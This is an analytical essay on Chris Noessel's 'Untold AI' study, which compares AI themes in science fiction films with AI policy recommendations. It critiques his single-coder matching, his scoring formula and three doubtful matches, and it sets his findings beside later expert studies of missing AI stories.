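**Building the right AI** is about what an AI system should be like. The films had takeaways about aligned goals, bias and human control, among other topics, but none about whether an AI can explain its reasoning or report its confidence, or whether people affected by its decisions can appeal to a human. Noessel thought films have plenty of good and bad AIs but rarely show what made them that way. The droid BB-8 in *Star Wars* is simply helpful, and AI villains tend to be inherently evil or have human motives such as revenge. He admitted that it is hard to write an interesting story about an AI that simply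 works well, and suggested putting one in the background.

**Building the AI right** covers methods and people, such as funding research, encouraging cooperation and involving a wider range of experts. Noessel explained the gap by saying that building things is not "cinegenic". It is slow and repetitive, and the product often looks wrong until just before the end, so films reduce it to a montage. *Person of Interest* came closest, but it showed the development of its AI only in flashbacks, when they mattered to the present-day plot. He thought a long television series, or a story in which bad methods produce a bad AI, might do better.

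This explains the absence of design tools (one of the seven, despite the pass) well enough, but it works less well for arguments over money or over who gets a say. *The Social Network* (2010) is a successful drama about the founding of a software company, and the drama comes mostly from people fighting over the company.

**Managing the risks** includes some popular subjects for films. Noessel found matches for banning autonomous weapons, protecting privacy and preventing any one group from monopolizing intelligence. He found none for liability law, fair criminal justice, sharing AI's benefits or managing the loss of jobs. He suggested that films show risks after something has gone wrong, whereas the manifestos call for people to find and avoid them beforehand.

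That doesn't really explain the gap on jobs, since mass unemployment is also something going wrong. The gap may not have mattered much to the public, because the Americans in Nader and colleagues' survey were already far more likely to name job losses than an AI takeover.

**Monitoring AIs** has two imperatives. Keeping watch for malicious AI had a match, but finding new ways to measure AI's effects and capabilities did not. Noessel first wrote that he had no idea why, since police and courtroom dramas offer ready-made formulas. Later in the same post he suggested that such a story takes too much exposition, because the writer would have to explain both the AI and the system that monitors it. *Minority Report* might have been an example if its predictions of crime came from an AI instead of three clairvoyant humans.

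**Encouraging an accurate cultural narrative** is the only group with no matches. Its imperatives are to avoid overhyping AI, to improve the public's understanding of it, to improve legislators' understanding of it, and to have researchers work with legislators. Noessel explained that these are about how to tell stories, not what to tell stories about. If so, the method could not have matched most of them to a film. A film that portrayed AI accurately would follow the manifestos' advice, but its takeaway would be about AI, not about accuracy.

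Noessel's own story ideas suggest that the subject can also supply a plot. In one, a hit show about stupid robot blunders makes the risks of AI seem laughable while an AI starts to take control. A reporter who tries to interview the show's author in person dies mysteriously.

Noessel also had a more general explanation for the gaps. He thought audiences know too little about AI to reject a silly premise, and producers approve whatever they think audiences will accept. If viewers knew more, he thought, they might reject *Electric Dreams* and take *Her* as a serious warning. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because viewers learn partly from what they watch, and thought the best way to persuade producers was to teach audiences more about AI. He had no data on how producers choose scripts, and many critics had already rejected *Electric Dreams*, which scored only 47% on Rotten Tomatoes.

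## How well the matching stands up

Whether a story counts as untold in this study depends on Noessel's judgement alone. He drew up both lists and decided which of their entries were related, but gave no rule for how close a match had to be. Nobody else tagged the lists independently, so he couldn't measure how often another reader would agree with him.

### One coder and no threshold

Researchers who sort texts or films into categories often ask two people to code the same material separately, and then check how well they agree. A simple percentage would be misleading here. Most takeaways have nothing to do with most imperatives, and two coders would agree about those pairs even if they disagreed about all the interesting ones. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

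κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Noessel's 35 takeaways and 48 imperatives make 1,680 possible pairs. As an invented example, suppose two coders each tag 84 of these pairs as related, with only 42 in common. The coders agree on 1,596 of the 1,680 pairs, or 95%, even though each rejects half of the other's matches. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47.

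The untold list is especially sensitive to such disagreements, because a single match removes an imperative from it. Suppose a second coder accepted all of Noessel's matches but had a 2% chance of seeing a new one in any pair he left blank. If these chances were independent, each untold imperative would have a probability of 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%, of leaving the list. At 1%, the probability would be about 30%. A slightly looser idea of "related" could therefore halve the list, although a real coder would also reject some of Noessel's matches, which could add other imperatives to it.

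Mistakes in tagging the shows affect the untold list much less, because a takeaway counts the same whether it appears in one show or twenty.

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) used more than one judge in a study of similar size, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They selected 115 fictional AI systems and analysed them with expert critics and writers, describing each by nine elements. They aimed to classify the AIs, so their results can't confirm or refute Noessel's matches, but a similar panel could have tested them.

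Noessel made his spreadsheet public, so readers can check his work. In the comments on the first *Untold AI* post, he thanked a reader for a "nice catch" about Samaritan, one of the two superintelligences in *Person of Interest*. Samaritan had been in the takeaways but missing from one of the spreadsheet's columns.

### Three doubtful matches

Some of the matches look wrong even by Noessel's own descriptions of the films. The three clearest cases all come from his group on building the right AI.

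Noessel listed "AI must be secure", meaning safe from wrongdoers, as untold. Yet the second most common takeaway in *Untold AI* is that evil people will use AI for evil ends. In his defence, the villains in these films often don't need to break in. In *Alien*, the company that sacrifices the crew owns both the ship's computer and the android on board, so better security would not have saved anyone.

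That defence doesn't cover the whole survey, though. In Noessel's own summary of *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, a hacked crime-suppression system gives members of a corrupt government a free pass. In *WarGames*, a teenager who means no harm dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Noessel counted a film about a tyrannical computer as a story about aligned goals, so by the same standard a film about a hacked AI counts as a story about security.

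Another untold imperative is to research and build superintelligences that balance each other. Yet one of the 35 takeaways is that multiple AIs will balance each other, so that none is an overwhelming threat, and *Untold AI* gives *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *Person of Interest* as examples. The best argument for not matching the takeaway to the imperative is that the imperative is about building a balance deliberately, whereas the balance in *Colossus* is accidental and short-lived. The United States and the Soviet Union each build a defence computer, and the two machines soon join forces to rule humanity.

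But Noessel's test never required the characters to follow the imperative. He also seems to have matched this takeaway to an imperative, since it isn't among the pure-fiction takeaways he listed. He probably matched it to the imperative to prevent intelligence monopolies, which he listed as seen. He gave avoiding an intelligence monopoly as the purpose of the balancing superintelligences too, so relating the takeaway to only one of the two imperatives looks like a plain mistake.

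An AI with inductive goals and models can infer causes from a few related facts instead of only following fixed rules. Noessel listed the imperative to build such an AI as seen in science fiction, but in the same part of the post he used it as an example of what films don't show. Both could be true if the list records whether any show qualifies and the text describes what shows usually do. His next post supports this reading, since it credits *Person of Interest* with illustrating "strong induction". If the text instead means that no show qualifies, the imperative belongs on the untold list.

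The table makes the three changes one after another, starting from the printed lists and leaving out the heading on public policy.

| Change | Matched | Untold |
|---|---|---|
| Noessel's lists | 22 | 25 |
| Count security as matched | 23 | 24 |
| Also count balancing superintelligences as matched | 24 | 23 |
| Also count inductive models as untold | 23 | 24 |

Between 23 and 26 of the 47 imperatives (49% to 55%) are untold, depending on which changes a reader accepts. This supports the finding that films miss about half of the imperatives, but the claim that they miss more than half may be wrong. It is worth checking the individual entries before using the list to choose a subject for a story.

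A second coder would probably question other entries. Noessel listed reliability as untold and commented that all the AI on screen is reliable. But in *RoboCop*, which he surveyed, a prototype police robot kills an executive during a demonstration because it fails to notice that he has dropped his gun. None of the 35 takeaways is about unreliable AI, so this gap arose before the matching began. Noessel also listed human-like learning as untold, although the eleventh most common takeaway is that AI will need human help with learning. Moving these two as well would leave 22 untold imperatives.

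### What the ranking rewards

Noessel also used the matches to rank the shows by how well they stick to the science. He announced the results in a script for a mock awards ceremony, the Fritzes, which he named after Fritz Lang, the director of *Metropolis*. A show gained one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for each myth. He then multiplied the total by the show's score on Rotten Tomatoes, which is the percentage of critics who reviewed it favourably:

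score = (matching takeaways − 5 × myths) × Rotten Tomatoes score

A hypothetical film with six matches, no myths and a 90% rating scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. One myth cuts that to (6 − 5) × 0.9 = 0.9, and two cut it to −3.6. When the score is negative, a lower rating raises it, so the same film with a 30% rating from critics would score −1.2 and rank higher. This doesn't affect the top ten, but it makes the bottom of the ranking meaningless.

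The winner was *Person of Interest*, which ran for five seasons from 2011 to 2016. In the series, a secret team uses a back door in the Machine, a government anti-terrorism AI, to save people from crimes. The team also fights Samaritan, a superintelligence without the Machine's constraints. Noessel credited the series with covering goal fixity, in which an AI resists changes to its goals, and perverse instantiation, in which it fulfils a goal in a way its makers never wanted. He found no myths in it. *Alien* came second and *Colossus* third, followed by *2001*, *Psycho-Pass: The Movie*, *Ex Machina*, the "Autofac" episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, *The Terminator*, *Metropolis* and *Prometheus*.

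Noessel wrote that the winner's lead was "beyond a margin of error", but he had no second set of tags to estimate the error from. He thought the series' length made its win more impressive, because it had so many chances to slip up. But a long series also has more chances to collect points. Each matching takeaway earns one point however briefly it appears, so a film that spends two hours on one problem can score at most 1.

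Good reviews also raise a show's place in the ranking. Noessel chose this to honour shows that told the right stories well, but critics don't favour those stories. The takeaway with the highest average rating, 96%, was that AI will not be able to fool us, which he had dismissed as narcissism. Shows in which an AI resists changes to its goals averaged 53%, and shows in which it interprets instructions in surprising ways averaged 52%. All three takeaways were uncommon, so these averages come from few shows.

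The ranking leaves unclear which takeaways Noessel counted as myths. He had complained that the *Terminator* series kept presenting AI as inherently evil, yet the first film came eighth, which it could hardly have done with a five-point penalty. A match also doesn't show that a film portrays AI realistically. *Alien* is in the ranking because a company uses AI for evil purposes and the AI's goals don't include human welfare, and a film could make both points with a technically implausible machine.

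### What experts thought was missing

Two groups of researchers have looked for similar gaps by asking experts. The first project began in November 2018, five months after Noessel published his list. Arizona State University ran it with the Open Technology Institute (OTI), part of the think tank New America. In *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018), New America complained that fiction kept recycling hopes and fears from *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*.

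Andrew Dana Hudson, Ed Finn and Ruth Wylie reported the project's results in 2021. They held a workshop and interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts to identify the themes that mattered most for AI's near future. They also led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction and drew up a preliminary taxonomy of the AI in them. They concluded that AI remained deeply ambiguous in both policy and culture. People struggled to say where a machine's intelligence begins and ends or how far it acts on its own, so they found AI hard to govern.

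Like Noessel, Hudson and colleagues thought that familiar plots such as the killer robot were far from the problems AI would soon cause. But Noessel began with recommendations and wanted stories to illustrate them, while Hudson and colleagues used stories to explore what policy should be. They commissioned six stories on the themes of intelligence and justice, and published them in the online magazine *Slate* with non-fiction responses. The justice theme is close to fair criminal justice, which is on Noessel's list of untold stories.

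Jennifer Chubb, Darren Reed and Peter Cowling asked about missing stories more directly. In interviews in the summer of 2020, they asked 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and the social sciences which stories about AI were common, how these differed from reality, who told them and which ones were missing. The scholars thought the common stories were polarized, presenting AI either as a threat or as the solution to everything.

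Above all, the scholars wanted more stories about the ordinary uses and benefits of AI. More than half mentioned art and creativity. Others suggested medicine, teaching, farming or sorting post, and one admitted that many such stories would be boring. Noessel similarly thinks that an AI that simply works well makes a poor plot. The scholars also wanted more stories about bias and injustice, which overlap with his imperatives on fairness.

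Noessel found no films about managing the loss of jobs, whereas the scholars named job loss as one of the common stories. Both can be right, because Noessel looked only at film and television, while the scholars were also thinking of the news and of what technology companies say. The findings also concern different stories, since a story about losing jobs need not cover what a government does afterwards.

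The scholars disagree with Noessel more seriously about superintelligence. Several of his imperatives concern it, but most of the scholars thought it belonged in fiction and distracted people from present problems. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and forecasters now expect general AI much sooner. That makes the objection weaker than it was in 2020, but it doesn't affect the scholars' preference for everyday stories.

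Chubb and colleagues also asked whose interests the stories serve. Noessel mostly blamed the gaps on the demands of drama and on what audiences know, while many of the scholars blamed the storytellers, especially technology companies with products to sell. The scholars also asked who gets to say what people want from AI. One of them, who had very poor eyesight, was eager for self-driving cars, but their partner hated the idea. It isn't obvious where such a disagreement would fit in a list of imperatives.

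Chubb and colleagues acknowledged that they studied experts' beliefs about stories rather than the stories themselves. Noessel's survey is stronger here, since anyone can watch the films and dispute his tags. Hudson and colleagues drew on both experts and a body of fiction, which makes theirs the best design of the three, but they didn't produce a list of gaps to compare with Noessel's.

### Are the films really about AI?

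All of Noessel's matches depend on fictional machines having something to do with real ones. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, objected to reading science fiction so literally. She argued that it is drama for a human audience and isn't meant to assess technology. Writers make AI human-like or autonomous because the drama needs it, whatever the technical limits. Hermann thought fictional AI was better understood as a metaphor for the human condition and for social and political problems. She argued that taking it literally distracts people from real risks, such as governments and companies using AI for surveillance and discrimination.

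On this reading, *Colossus* might be mainly about the Cold War, so its match with the imperative on aligned goals would be a coincidence. *Metropolis* is about class, and its robot is a weapon the rich use against the poor.

Noessel had answered a version of this objection in 2018. In *Untold AI* he imagined D. F. Jones, who wrote the novel behind *Colossus*, protesting that only this one super AI was a fascist. Noessel replied with the rule he used for every takeaway, which was to go by what viewers could reasonably infer. He agreed that science fiction sometimes gets its power from using the future as a metaphor for the present, but he thought people still learned about AI from it.

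Vicsek and Pinter's interviews give some support to both Hermann and Noessel, since most of the students discounted the films as exaggerations but still drew on them to imagine the future. Hermann's objection weakens the pure-fiction list more than the untold one. Noessel wanted people to stop telling the pure-fiction stories, but some of them may be good stories about something other than AI. The untold list is less affected because a recommendation that no film addresses is missing whether or not the films are about AI.

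The comparison also assumes that the manifestos are independent of science fiction, which is only partly true. Stuart Armstrong opened *Smarter Than Us*, one of Noessel's nine documents, with a scene about the Terminator. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. Bostrom later built on Good's idea in *Superintelligence*. When *2001* agrees with a manifesto, the filmmakers and the researchers may have got the idea from the same people, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the film is right about AI.

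### Writing different stories

*Stories for the Future 2024*, a workshop at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tried to move beyond Hollywood's usual plots. HAI's booklet about the workshop, published in March 2025, offered writers current research as raw material. The examples include language models that decode whale sounds, small models for composing music, AI agents that simulate small societies, techniques for identifying machine-generated text, and language models that are more persuasive than the average person.

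These subjects would produce unfamiliar films, but most wouldn't fill the gaps Noessel found. Decoding whale sounds fits the imperative that AI should help solve problems humans can't solve alone, and composing music fits the one on augmenting people, but he had already found matches for both imperatives. Simulated societies come closer to an untold imperative, because a writer could use them to show people testing a policy or a new AI before releasing it. None of the five examples is about liability law, criminal justice or who shares in AI's benefits. HAI began with what researchers can now build, and a writer who uses its examples still has to decide what people should do about the technology.
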